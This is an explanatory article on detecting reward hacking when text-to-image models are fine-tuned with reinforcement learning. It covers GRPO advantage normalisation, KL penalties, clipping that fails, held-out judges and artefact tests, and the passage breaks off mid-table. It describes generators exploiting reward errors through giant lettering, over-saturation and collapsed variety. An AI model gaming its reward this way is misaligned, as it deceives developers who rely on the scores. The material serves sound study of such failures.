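# Detecting Reward Hacking When Image Generators Are Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning

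## Fine-tuning on a learned reward and how it goes wrong

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture. Developers first train it on a large collection of captioned images to learn what a picture with a given caption usually looks like. After this stage, it still miscounts objects, misspells words on shop signs and mixes up colours. Many developers therefore add a second, shorter stage called reward fine-tuning. They choose a function that scores each image, then adjust the network by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until its images score higher. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, used reward fine-tuning to raise the accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a test of object counts, colours and positions from 63% to 95%. Liu, He and Li (2026), in *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, count more than 200 papers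 related to Flow-GRPO since mid-2025.

Fine-tuning maximises a score called the training reward. The developer's true objective is good, varied images that match their prompts, but no formula measures this directly, so the training reward is an imperfect substitute. If training goes on long enough, the training reward keeps rising while the images get worse, leave out parts of the prompt or start to look alike. To catch this in time, developers have to rely on indirect signs: the training logs, scores from automatic judges that weren't used in training, the statistical distance between two sets of images, the variety across repeated runs of one prompt, the divergence from the original model, and the preferences of people who compare images without knowing which model made them.

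### From noise to an image

A diffusion model is a network that has learned to reverse the process of adding random noise to a photograph, a little at a time, until only noise is left. At each step it takes in the current noisy image, the step number and the prompt, and estimates a slightly cleaner image. The sampler, the procedure that runs the network, then draws the next image at random from a narrow bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) around that estimate. After a few dozen steps the noise is gone and a picture remains.

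Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 are flow-matching models, a close relative. Their training draws a straight line between an image x₀ and a sample of pure noise x₁:

x_t = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · x₁, with t between 0 and 1

The network learns to predict the velocity along this line, x₁ − x₀, from the mixture x_t. To make a picture, the sampler starts from noise at t = 1 and follows the predicted velocity back to t = 0, in 40 steps by default for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. These steps add no randomness, so the picture depends only on the prompt and the starting noise, and a number called the random seed fixes the starting noise. Ten different seeds should give ten visibly different pictures for the same prompt.

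### Denoising as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning makes well-rewarded choices more probable, so it needs a probability it can compute and adjust. The probability of a finished image is intractable because the same image can arise along countless paths of intermediate noise, all of which would have to be added up. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) and, independently, *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues) instead treat each denoising step as a decision. Each decision takes the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image as input and produces the next, slightly cleaner image. The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it is the score of the finished image. Each step is a draw from a Gaussian with a known mean and variance, so a short formula gives its probability, which training can then raise or lower.

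Flow models don't draw random noise at each step, so Liu and colleagues add it in Flow-GRPO. Their sampler also corrects the velocity so that the partly denoised images at any given t have the same distribution as they would without the added noise. They also found that using ten steps per image during training, instead of the full 40, made training more than four times as fast without lowering the final reward. The finished model still uses 40 steps.

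The most common training method is now group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which came to image generation from language models. For each prompt the model makes a group of G images. The reward function scores each one, and a single formula turns the scores into advantages:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward of image i and std is the standard deviation within the group. The next update makes all the steps that led to image i more probable if A_i is positive and less probable if it is negative. A clipping rule limits how much one update can change any of these probabilities.

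An image therefore counts as good or bad only in comparison with the other images in its group, and dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate small differences between them. Rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Rewards of 0.500, 0.502, 0.504 and 0.506 give the same advantages, although the differences are a hundred times smaller and may be meaningless. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) points out that reward models often give similar images nearly equal scores, so the formula magnifies meaningless differences. In the paper's experiments, leaving out the division reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

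When the reward is a differentiable network, developers can instead back-propagate through the reward model and the denoising steps to compute how each of the generator's weights affects the score, then adjust the weights to raise it. Fan and colleagues decided against this because it takes a lot of memory and can become numerically unstable. Newer methods treat the finished image as a single decision and replace its unknown probability with a lower bound that can be computed. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) write in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* that such methods are reported to train up to about 50 times faster at comparable reward and image quality. Faster training does not correct errors in the reward, and the optimiser reaches them sooner.

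### What the common rewards measure

The oldest reward in regular use is the Aesthetic Score, a small linear model on top of CLIP, a network that turns images and texts into comparable lists of numbers. According to Black and colleagues, the linear model was trained on 176,000 human ratings from 1 to 10, and most of the top-rated images were artworks. The score depends only on the image, not the prompt, so a beautiful picture scores just as well when it shows the wrong thing.

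PickScore takes the prompt as input as well as the image. It was trained on a large set of human choices between two images for the same prompt, and its score mixes visual quality with faithfulness to the prompt. HPSv2, the second version of the Human Preference Score, uses the same principle but was trained on a different collection of human choices. ImageReward was trained on human assessments of prompts and images together. All three combine several judgements into one score, so a higher score does not show which judgement improved.

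The remaining two are rules, and they are much narrower. The OCR reward (optical character recognition) runs a text reader over the image and compares the result with the words in the prompt:

r = max(1 − N_e / N_ref, 0)

N_e is the smallest number of single-character edits that turns the recognised text into the requested text, and N_ref is the length of the requested text. If the prompt asks for a sign that says OPEN and the recognised text is OPFN, the reward is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, regardless of what else is in the picture.

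GenEval, a benchmark of compositional prompts such as "a photo of a yellow dining table and a pink dog", uses an object detector to check images. Liu and colleagues turned these checks into a reward. For counting, the reward is one minus the relative error, so an image with three giraffes instead of four earns 0.75. For position and colour, the right number of objects earns part of the reward, and the right position or colour earns the rest. The score does not depend on whether the giraffes look like living animals or stickers, as long as the detector recognises them.

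He and colleagues trace the errors of these rewards to two sources. A reward model learned from human preferences is accurate only for images like those in its training data, and a rule-based reward checks only certain attributes. Both therefore give high scores to some images that nobody would want. Whether the generator produces such images depends on how strongly and how far training optimizes the reward.

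### The penalty and where it leads

Training on the reward alone gives the model no reason to keep anything that the reward leaves out. Fan and colleagues feared that it would overfit to the reward and throw away skills it already had. They therefore added a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the frozen copy of the generator from before reward fine-tuning. Write p for the distribution of images that the model in training produces for some prompt, and p_ref for that of the reference model. The objective is then:

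maximise (average of r(x) over images x from p) − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

The KL divergence is the average, over images from p, of log(p(x) / p_ref(x)). It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as p assigns more probability to images that the reference model rarely makes. In practice, developers estimate it from the individual denoising steps. A larger β penalizes divergence from the reference model more heavily.

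This problem has an exact solution:

p_opt(x) = p_ref(x) · exp(r(x) / β) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To check that p_opt maximizes the objective, we can rewrite the objective in terms of p_opt as β · log Z − β · KL(p ‖ p_opt). The first term does not depend on p. The second is never above zero and reaches zero when p equals p_opt.

The ideal end of training, p_opt, is thus the reference distribution with the probability of every image multiplied by exp(reward/β). A large β hardly changes the distribution, while a small β concentrates probability on the few images with the highest scores. Many runs set β to zero, which removes the penalty. Real runs do not usually reach p_opt, but training moves the model toward it.

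He and colleagues use the formula to show what an error in the reward does. For any two images,

p_opt(x₁) / p_opt(x₂) = (p_ref(x₁) / p_ref(x₂)) · exp((r(x₁) − r(x₂)) / β)

Suppose a prompt asks for a street scene with a sign, and the reference model makes two pictures equally often. The first shows words in giant upright letters and little of the street. The second, which most people would prefer, shows a pleasant street with the correct words on a slanted sign. *GDRO* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the OCR reward gave correct but slanted text 0.50 and large, straightened text the full 1.0. If our two pictures get the same scores, their relative probability after fine-tuning depends only on β and the reward difference of 0.5, because the reference probabilities cancel. At β = 0.1, a value picked for illustration, the first picture becomes e⁵, or about 148, times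 as probable as the second.

To separate the reward's error from its legitimate part, suppose the true objective gave each image a value v on the same scale, and write r = v + e, where e is the error. The ratio is then the one a perfect reward would have produced, multiplied by exp((e₁ − e₂) / β). An error that is equal for both images cancels out. A difference in error changes the ratio exponentially, and halving β squares that factor. He and colleagues argue from this that the penalty is needed only for images whose reward is wrong, but applying that rule would require a way to identify them.

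### Over-optimisation and reward hacking

Over-optimisation is the stage of training when the training reward keeps rising while the true objective falls. One possible cause is reward hacking, in which the model gains training reward by exploiting errors in that reward instead of making better images. The two usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. A model may exploit an error and still improve overall because it is also learning something useful. It may also get worse without exploiting any error, because it forgets skills that the reward doesn't measure.

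*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey mainly about language models, describes how reward hacking usually develops. Early in training, a high reward goes along with real quality. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where a high reward no longer reliably indicates quality. This is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

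*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a stricter, two-part definition of reward hacking. First, the training reward must correlate positively with the true objective over the base policy's behaviour, which for an image generator means the reference model's images. Second, the optimised model must score lower on the true objective, on average, than the reference model. He et al. adopt the second part for image generation.

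The first part excludes cases where the reward was never a reasonable stand-in for the true objective. A model trained on the exact negative of the true objective would produce worse images, but it would be odd to call that hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate the full pattern with a traffic simulator. Average speed is a fair measure of good traffic as long as people drive normally. But automated cars trained to maximise it learn to block the on-ramps. Vehicles on the motorway then go faster, which raises the average speed, while the drivers on the ramps never reach their destinations.

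The second part sets a low threshold. Suppose people would rate the reference model's images 5 out of 10 on average, and would rate three successive checkpoints (saved copies of the model from different points in training) 7, 6 and 4, while the training reward rises throughout. Over-optimisation begins after the first checkpoint, but only the last counts as reward hacking in the strict sense, because it rates below the reference model. A developer who waited for strict hacking would miss the best model, so over-optimisation is the more useful notion for deciding when to stop. The strict notion is useful for judging whether the fine-tuning was worth doing at all. Plain GRPO without a penalty can fail even that test. In a run that He and colleagues trained on the OCR reward, the model ended below the reference model on variety and on every held-out score they report. Those scores are only stand-ins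 for the true objective, but it is hard to read the result as a success.

A noisy or mistaken reward can look like reward hacking, but it is only a precondition for it. The OCR reward made an error when it scored the slanted text 0.50, but the model that drew the text lost reward as a result, so it did not exploit the error. Reward errors do harm when they skew scores in the same direction often enough that training moves the model in that direction.

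Unstable training is usually easy to tell from reward hacking, because reward and image quality fall together. Liu and colleagues found that too much added noise in the sampler ruined the images and drove the reward to zero, so training failed. But some cases show signs of both. In the GDRO experiments, Wang and colleagues also trained a model by direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse images. Its GenEval score kept rising while more and more of its images collapsed.

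Changes of style are the hardest to classify. When Black and colleagues trained on the Aesthetic Score, a model that had made naturalistic pictures began making artistic drawings. Whether that is a success or damage depends on whether the developer wants illustrations or photographs. In another experiment, they used prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike" and rewarded the match between the prompt and a description of the image by LLaVA, a vision-language model. The pictures came to fit the prompts much better, but nearly all of them also became more cartoon-like, which nobody had asked for. Black and colleagues suggest that animals doing human things may appear mostly as cartoons in the original training data, or that LLaVA may find simple cartoons easier to recognise. Only the second would be reward hacking, and the pictures look the same either way. A developer can settle at least part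 of the question by writing down, before training starts, which changes of style are welcome.

### Three kinds of damage

The most familiar kind of reward hacking lowers image quality. Colours become over-saturated, so that a face glows orange, or a body has an arm in the wrong place. He et al. name extreme saturation and visual noise as typical ways of exploiting a reward model, and *PAST* (2026) lists structural distortions, loss of detail and uniform patterns. The problem is not confined to one badly chosen reward. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that preference rewards and rewards for consistency with the prompt both lead to images prone to visible artefacts, and that training on several rewards at once only partly helps.

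The second kind is lost prompt content, where the image may be clean but lacks something the prompt asked for. OCR training produces the clearest example, because larger letters are easier for the text reader to recognize. In the GDRO experiments, Wang and colleagues show a prompt for a map with words on it. After GRPO training, the words fill the picture and none of the map's features remain.

The third kind, lost variety, is visible only when several images are compared. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on PickScore without the KL penalty, its outputs converged on one style, and different seeds gave nearly identical pictures. This can happen because the objective, average reward, scores each image separately, so a model that makes the same high-scoring picture every time is not penalized. Back-propagation has the same weakness, and *Explore or Converge?* (2026) lists this collapse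 among its typical failures, alongside repetitive structures and over-amplified local patterns.

What goes wrong depends partly on the reward. In the human evaluation in *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025), training on PickScore improved aesthetics but lowered image quality, while training on OCR improved the match with the text but worsened aesthetics.

A metric that detects one kind of damage may miss another. In the PickScore run that produced near-identical pictures, the automatic quality scores did not fall, because each picture was fine on its own. A measure of variety can miss pictures that ignore the prompt, since ten banners in ten different colours are varied even if the prompt asked for a map. Even a score for faithfulness to the prompt can rise as the pictures get worse. When Wang and colleagues trained on GenEval with GRPO, the pictures became so flat that they were almost drawings,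 yet an automatic judge scored them higher for matching the prompt than the reference model's pictures. GenEval prompts name only objects and their attributes, so the lost detail was not needed to match them.

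## What the training reward and other logs show

A GRPO run computes most of its own diagnostics. Each update produces the reward of each image, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for each prompt, and the change in the probability of each denoising step. Saving these numbers takes almost no extra work, so developers usually look at them first. But they all come from the training reward or the optimiser, so none of them measures the images independently.

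### Why a rising reward proves little

The reward r is again the sum of the image's true value v and the reward's error e (r = v + e). The log contains only the average of r. If that average rises by 0.10, v may have risen by 0.10 while e stayed the same, or v may have fallen by 0.10 while e rose by 0.20. The reward curve is the same in both cases. A rising curve does show that the optimiser works, which rules out the unstable runs where reward and quality fall together.

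Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, recorded two runs in which the reward rose while image quality fell. They trained FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO on 5,000 prompts, with groups of eight images. With HPSv2 as the reward, image quality started to collapse around training step 160 and the colours became severely over-saturated, but the score kept rising. The score also rose with another learned reward, UnifiedReward, but those images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style, which is nearly the opposite kind of damage.

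### Small gaps, full-sized updates

Wang and colleagues trace both failures to the division by the standard deviation in the GRPO formula. Scores of 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72 get the same advantages (−1.22, 0 and +1.22) as scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, because the formula multiplies the small gaps by about 122 and the large ones by about 4. They call the result an "illusory advantage".

This matters most when the reward has a consistent bias. If a reward model gives slightly more saturated images an extra 0.01, that 0.01 determines the ranking whenever the images in a group are otherwise equally good. The image generator then gets a full-sized update towards saturation, and this happens on prompt after prompt.

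The evidence for this account is mixed. HPSv2's scores were more tightly clustered than UnifiedReward's, and its run collapsed sooner, as the account predicts. But the two reward models also differ in other ways, so Wang and colleagues ran a control that kept UnifiedReward but replaced each image's score with its win rate, the share of the other images in the group that it outscored. The drift towards dark images became much weaker.

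This control does not isolate the effect of small gaps, however. Scores of 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72 become win rates of 0, 0.5 and 1, which the formula again turns into advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. Win rates do remove the size of each margin. Scores of 0.70, 0.71 and 0.90 would normally give advantages of −0.76, −0.65 and +1.41, but with win rates the highest score gets only +1.22. The improvement may therefore come from weaker incentives to produce extreme scores.

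Experiments that change the division itself give more direct evidence. He and colleagues found that dropping it reduced the damage but did not end it. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports a similar result for text. Dropping the division improved both quality and diversity when the reward was noisy, but made little difference when it was not. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead. They also raise each image's distance from its group mean to a power above one, which shrinks small gaps relative to large ones. Their version of FLUX.1 Dev scored 0.67 on GenEval, against 0.66 for the reference model and 0.54 for a model trained with DanceGRPO, a GRPO variant with the usual division. The division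 thus seems to amplify errors already in the reward.

The logged advantages are therefore useless as a diagnostic, because within each group they average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1, whatever the images look like. Developers need to record each group's standard deviation of rewards before dividing by it. If it shrinks, training is responding to smaller and smaller differences in reward. Sun and colleagues suggest filtering out prompts whose images differ little in reward.

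### A limit that does not hold

GRPO's clipping rule depends on the ratio between a denoising step's probability under the updated model and its probability under the model that made the image:

ratio = p_new(step) / p_old(step)

If the image has a positive advantage, the step stops contributing to the update once the ratio exceeds 1 + ε, where ε is a small number the developer sets. If the advantage is negative, the step stops contributing once the ratio falls below 1 − ε.

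Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, found that the upper limit fails in flow models. Let d be the difference between the old and new means of a denoising step's Gaussian, divided by the standard deviation of the noise, and let z be the noise that the sampler drew. Then

log ratio = −‖d‖²/2 − d·z

The noise z averages zero, so the average log ratio is −‖d‖²/2, which is negative as soon as the model has changed. In practice the ratios cluster below 1, and steps with a positive advantage rarely reach 1 + ε. Clipping therefore still limits how hard training pushes the model away from low-scoring images, but it rarely limits the push towards high-scoring ones. Late denoising steps add less noise, which makes d larger and spreads the ratios more widely, so nearly all the clipping happens there.

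Developers can check for this by logging, for each denoising step, the share of ratios above the upper limit and the share below the lower limit. In the Flow-GRPO baseline that Wang and colleagues examined, the share above was zero throughout, and the share below was large only at the last step. Developers who logged only the combined share would have seen a figure above zero and could have wrongly concluded that the rule was working. Wang and colleagues' method, GRPO-Guard, re-centres the log ratios and evens out their spread and the size of the gradients across steps. With this method, the two shares were roughly equal at every step.

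To measure the effect on the images, Wang and colleagues compared the training reward with what they call a gold score. It is the average of HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, scaled so that the reference model scores 1.00. These are their results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium:

| Training reward (number of updates) | Reward before training | Flow-GRPO: reward | Flow-GRPO: gold score | GRPO-Guard: reward | GRPO-Guard: gold score |
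|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval (1,860) | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| OCR (480) | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| PickScore (1,020) | 21.5 | 23.1 | 1.16 | 23.3 | 1.20 |

After 480 updates on the OCR reward, the two models differ by only 0.01 in training reward but by 0.11 in gold score, and the model with the higher reward has the lower gold score.

Three automatic judges, rather than people, produce the gold score. It rose by 16% in the Flow-GRPO run on PickScore, even though the trained model drew nearly identical faces from different seeds and distorted people's bodies.

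Lopsided clipping is evidence that a safeguard is missing, not that the model has already been damaged. Balanced clipping doesn't rule out damage either, since the GRPO-Guard model trained on GenEval still lost 11% of its gold score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot remove hacking caused by flaws in the reward model.

### Logging each component separately

Many developers train on a sum or average of several rewards, which can rise even as one of those rewards falls. For example, in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned NVIDIA's video generator Cosmos2.5 on the average of three scores: visual quality, motion quality and alignment with the text. Of the methods they tried on the 2-billion-parameter model, DanceGRPO reached the highest average in both text-to-video generation and image-to-video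 generation, which uses text and a starting image. But its text-alignment score fell by 16% in text-to-video and 28% in image-to-video.

Those percentages do not match the paper's own breakdown of the scores, in which text alignment falls from 1.69 to 1.50 (11%) and from 1.57 to 1.46 (7%). The paper does not explain the difference, but both sets of figures show a decline. The average score hid this loss in the text-to-video setting. It rose from 0.41 to 0.72 because motion quality rose by 0.61 and visual quality by 0.50, while text alignment fell by only 0.19.

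Ye and colleagues treat such a trade-off as a sign of reward hacking. It could also be a reasonable choice, since some developers would accept a looser match with the prompt in return for much better motion. Setting a minimum score for each component before training makes it easier to tell an acceptable drop from one that is being excused after the fact.

Logging a separate curve for each reward component needs no extra computation. *MixGRPO* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2025), for example, normalises each reward separately and then adds the results, so the run already calculates every component's mean and standard deviation. Normalising this way also makes the separate logs more important, because a component whose scores barely differ still gets as much weight as the others.

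Component curves can only reveal damage that at least one component measures. In the DanceGRPO run that ended at 0.54 on GenEval, Sun and colleagues trained on HPS-v2.1 and CLIPScore, which measures the similarity between image and prompt. HPS-v2.1 rose and CLIPScore stayed roughly flat, although CLIPScore had twice the weight of HPS-v2.1. Neither curve showed that the model had become much worse at following prompts. Its score for counting objects, for instance, dropped from 0.74 to 0.52.

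### Slope, plateau and spread

Ye and colleagues write that they have not found a reliable way to detect reward hacking automatically, but they suggest that a steep rise in reward or a sharp fall in its standard deviation may be a sign of it.

A steep rise in reward is a plausible warning sign because a shortcut such as larger lettering works for many prompts at once. When Wang and colleagues weighted the denoising steps differently in the GRPO-Guard experiments, the OCR reward rose much faster and over-optimisation began much earlier. But the slope also depends on settings such as the learning rate and the strength of the KL penalty. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that the penalty mainly changes the speed of training, and that runs with and without it show similar hacking at similar rewards. A gentle slope may therefore mean only that hacking is slower.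 The paper also reports that hacking can begin very early in training when the reward is a rule, and developers expect the reward to climb quickly at that stage anyway.

A plateau may mean that the model has stopped improving or that the reward can't rise much further. *CAST* (Yu and Lu, 2026) scored 307,772 images from four strong open models with PickScore. Each model's average was between 0.887 and 0.907, with a standard deviation of less than 5% of the average. The small remaining differences had little to do with whether an image matched its prompt. Given two images for the same prompt, PickScore and GenEval 2, a stricter test of objects, counts and positions, agreed on the better one only 52.5% to 56.7% of the time, barely more often than chance. Because GRPO turns even such small differences into full-sized updates, the images can keep changing while the reward stays flat. A long plateau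 is therefore a good reason to stop, since further training adds risk without raising the reward.

The best evidence on reward variance comes from Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), who treat low variance late in training as an indicator of hacking in *RewardDance*. They fine-tuned the image generator Seedream with reward models of 1 to 26 billion parameters and measured the variance over windows of 1,000 training iterations. It fell almost to zero with the smaller reward models but stayed high with the largest. People's ratings of how well the images matched their prompts rose from 74.1 to 84.8 with the largest reward model, but only to 74.9 with the smallest.

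This is a correlation across five reward models, and the largest was also the most accurate, which alone could explain the better images. Despite its low variance, the run with the smallest reward model ended slightly above its starting point on these ratings.

The spread of rewards can also shrink because training succeeds. If a reward lies between 0 and 1 and its mean is m, its variance cannot exceed m(1 − m). This limits the standard deviation to 0.5 when the mean is 0.5, and to about 0.1 when the mean is 0.99. If a model really learns to spell, the spread of its OCR reward will therefore fall.

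An alarm for falling reward spread could also miss reward hacking. On Ye and colleagues' test videos, the standard deviation of the DanceGRPO model's reward in the text-to-video setting rose from 0.520 before fine-tuning to 0.683 after it, even though text alignment worsened. Such an alarm would not have gone off on these figures. They do not refute Ye and colleagues' suggestion, however, because they cover finished videos for many prompts rather than groups during training.

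Neither Ye and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues tested slope or spread as a detector. A proper test would set a threshold in advance, apply it to many runs in which people had marked where the images began to get worse, and count the misses and false alarms. Without such a test, a sudden change in either curve is best used as a cue to save a checkpoint and look at images from a fixed set of prompts and seeds.

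## Held-out reward models and AI judges

The training reward alone cannot separate an image's true value from the reward's error. A held-out evaluator can help by providing a second score that training does not optimise. Developers save checkpoints while training on one reward, then score images from each checkpoint with the held-out evaluator. They look for the point where the held-out score starts to fall while the training reward keeps rising.

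The held-out score is m = v + f, where v is the image's true value and f is the evaluator's error. In the earlier case, v falls by 0.10 while the training reward rises by 0.10. If f does not change, m falls by 0.10 and reveals the decline. If f rises by 0.10, m stays flat. If f rises by 0.16, m rises by 0.06 and the decline looks like an improvement. The test therefore works only to the extent that the evaluator's error is independent of the training reward's error.

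### Finding where the scores part

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced an early systematic form of the test, "cross-reward generalization", in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on each of three rewards and evaluated each resulting model with a reward it had not been trained on. They used ImageReward to evaluate the model trained on the Aesthetic Score, PickScore for the one trained on HPSv2, and HPSv2 for the one trained on PickScore.

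Zhang and colleagues plotted the held-out score against the training reward instead of the number of steps, so fast and slow methods can be compared at the same training reward. When they updated the weights 100 times per epoch instead of twice, Black and colleagues' method learned faster but over-optimised more. They treat either a fall or a slow rise in the held-out score as a sign of over-optimisation. A slow rise is weaker evidence, since a model can become much better at one thing without improving much at another.

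He et al. report a clear case of diverging scores. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval with DiffusionNFT, which does not need the probabilities of denoising steps, and kept a KL penalty. One of their held-out evaluators was HPSv3, a successor to HPSv2 built on a vision-language model.

| Score | Reference model | Step 400 | Step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval (training reward) | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
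| HPSv3 | 9.70 | 11.51 | 10.04 |
| ImageReward | 0.83 | 1.14 | 0.89 |
| PickScore | 22.40 | 22.54 | 21.96 |
| Aesthetic Score | 5.07 | 4.87 | 4.55 |
| CLIPScore | 28.2 | 29.1 | 29.0 |

Between steps 400 and 1,200, the training reward rose and all five held-out scores fell. Someone who compared only the last checkpoint with the reference model would have seen three scores up and two down, and could have called the run a mixed success. The test must include intermediate checkpoints to show that an earlier model was better.

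Small changes, such as the 0.1 drop in CLIPScore, may be noise. He et al. computed these scores on 200 prompts with four images each. Using the same prompts and seeds at every checkpoint removes some of the noise, but choosing the checkpoint with the highest held-out score favours checkpoints whose scores are too high by chance. Yu and Lu therefore chose checkpoints using a separate set of 256 prompts rather than their final benchmarks.

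Agreement between the training score and the held-out score applies only to the training steps over which both were measured. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained for 150 steps on their own reward model and held out PickScore. Both scores rose, and they saw no obvious reward hacking, but they report that longer optimisation can insert unwanted objects or make the style drift.

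### Four rewards and eight metrics

Hong and colleagues, in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, tracked many evaluators at once. They fine-tuned Janus-Pro-1B, a small model that builds images from discrete tokens instead of denoising them, for about 3,000 steps with each of four rewards:

- HPS, the human preference score.
- GDino, which uses the object detector Grounding DINO to check whether the requested objects are there.
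- ORM, a fine-tuned multimodal language model that judges whether the image matches the prompt.
- HPS and GDino combined.

Four of the eight metrics mainly measure appearance: HPS, the Aesthetic Score, PickScore and DeQA (a model of image quality). Three measure how well the image matches the prompt: GDino, ORM and VQAScore, which is based on a vision-language model's answers to questions about the image. The eighth, UnifiedReward, measures both.

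Most gains were in metrics from the same family as the one used for training. Training on HPS raised HPS and the Aesthetic Score but lowered the scores for correct composition and match with the prompt. Training on GDino or ORM raised that score but lowered HPS, the Aesthetic Score and DeQA. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently in any run. The combined reward gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the images were still over-saturated. A developer who trained on HPS and held out only the Aesthetic Score would have seen both improve.

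A second experiment with the larger Janus-Pro-7B gave similar curves. Training on GDino raised the GDino and ORM scores, both of which depend on recognisable objects, but did not improve HPS, the Aesthetic Score or DeQA.

Hong and colleagues found structural artefacts under all four rewards, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. They concluded that none of the rewards reliably enforces correct local structure.

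On the WISE benchmark, where GPT-4o rates the images, all four trained versions of the 1B model scored higher for realism (0.41 to 0.48) than the reference model (0.36). Either GPT-4o missed the artefacts, or the images improved overall despite them, which is plausible for such a weak starting model. The damage is clearer in the 7B model trained on HPS, whose realism score fell from 0.55 to 0.47 and prompt consistency from 0.43 to 0.42, while its aesthetics score rose from 0.55 to 0.65.

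### Testing the judges on flawed images

Hong and colleagues then tested the evaluators. They collected 202 pairs of images in which people had marked one image as clean and the other as containing artefacts. An evaluator earned one point for scoring the clean image higher and half a point for a tie.

| Evaluator | Accuracy | Clean image higher | Flawed image higher | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArtifactReward | 0.80 | 161 | 39 | 2 |
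| ImageReward | 0.68 | 133 | 62 | 7 |
| UnifiedReward | 0.65 | 86 | 24 | 92 |
| GDino | 0.58 | 46 | 13 | 143 |
| ORM | 0.56 | 39 | 14 | 149 |
| HPS | 0.53 | 108 | 94 | 0 |
| Aesthetic Score | 0.42 | 84 | 118 | 0 |

Guessing at random 202 times would give an accuracy between about 0.43 and 0.57 in 95% of cases. HPS is within that range, so its accuracy at separating clean images from flawed ones on this test is indistinguishable from chance. The Aesthetic Score and MANIQA, another image-quality model, are slightly below the range, with MANIQA at 0.39. Both scored the flawed image higher more often than the clean one, so their scores might rise as artefacts become more common.

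UnifiedReward gave different scores to only 110 of the pairs and tied on the rest, but the clean image scored higher in 86 of those 110, or 78%. In monitoring, such a judge's average score over thousands of images should still fall when artefacts increase greatly, though perhaps only slightly. More images would not help much with HPS, because its errors in the two directions nearly cancel out. The average also depends on how far apart the scores were, which the table does not show.

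ArtifactReward, the best performer, is Hong and colleagues' own. It asks the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts, and computes

score = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

from the probabilities of the two answers. An automatic procedure improved the wording of the question by using about 200 labelled images. This gives ArtifactReward an advantage over the other evaluators, which nobody had tuned for the task. Its score did not rise meaningfully in any of the four runs. This shows that training on the existing rewards did not make artefacts rarer, but not that it made them more common.

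Hong and colleagues also added ArtifactReward to the training reward, so it was no longer a held-out evaluator in those runs. For the 1B model trained on HPS, this raised GPT-4o's realism rating from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered its aesthetics rating from 0.61 to 0.55. They attribute the drop to less exaggerated colours, so a falling aesthetics score does not necessarily indicate reward hacking.

### A corrected score

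In the GDRO experiments, Wang and colleagues combined the training reward and a judge into a single number. They fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev on the OCR reward and had UnifiedReward rate the images from 1 to 5 for alignment with the prompt, coherence and style. With r as the OCR reward and û as the average of the three ratings,

corrected score = r · (û − 3) + 0.2

They subtract 3 because û is mostly between 3 and 4, and add 0.2 only to make the curves easier to draw. These are the results for Flow-GRPO:

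| Checkpoint | OCR reward r | Average rating û | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.584 | 3.426 | 0.449 |
| Step 160 | 0.871 | 3.400 | 0.548 |
| Step 400 | 0.954 | 3.295 | 0.481 |

From step 160 to step 400, the reward rises by 9%, while û − 3 falls by 26%, from 0.400 to 0.295. Their product falls, so the corrected score is higher at the earlier checkpoint.

This ranking depends on the number subtracted from û. With 2 instead of 3, the products would be 1.400 × 0.871 = 1.22 at step 160 and 1.295 × 0.954 = 1.24 at step 400, so the later checkpoint would score higher. The same is true for any number below about 2.19. Subtracting 3 sets how much lost quality a more readable sign can offset, and nothing in the formula justifies that choice.

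The corrected score can also hide damage, because it rises with the training reward. It puts step 160 well above the reference model, although people in the paper's user study preferred the reference model's images for both alignment and quality. The average rating û had already fallen slightly by step 160. Plotting r and û separately would have shown this decline, so the combined score should be reported alongside the separate curves.

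Training on GenEval exposed another problem. As reward hacking worsened and the pictures lost detail, the alignment rating kept rising:

| Checkpoint | GenEval | Alignment | Coherence | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
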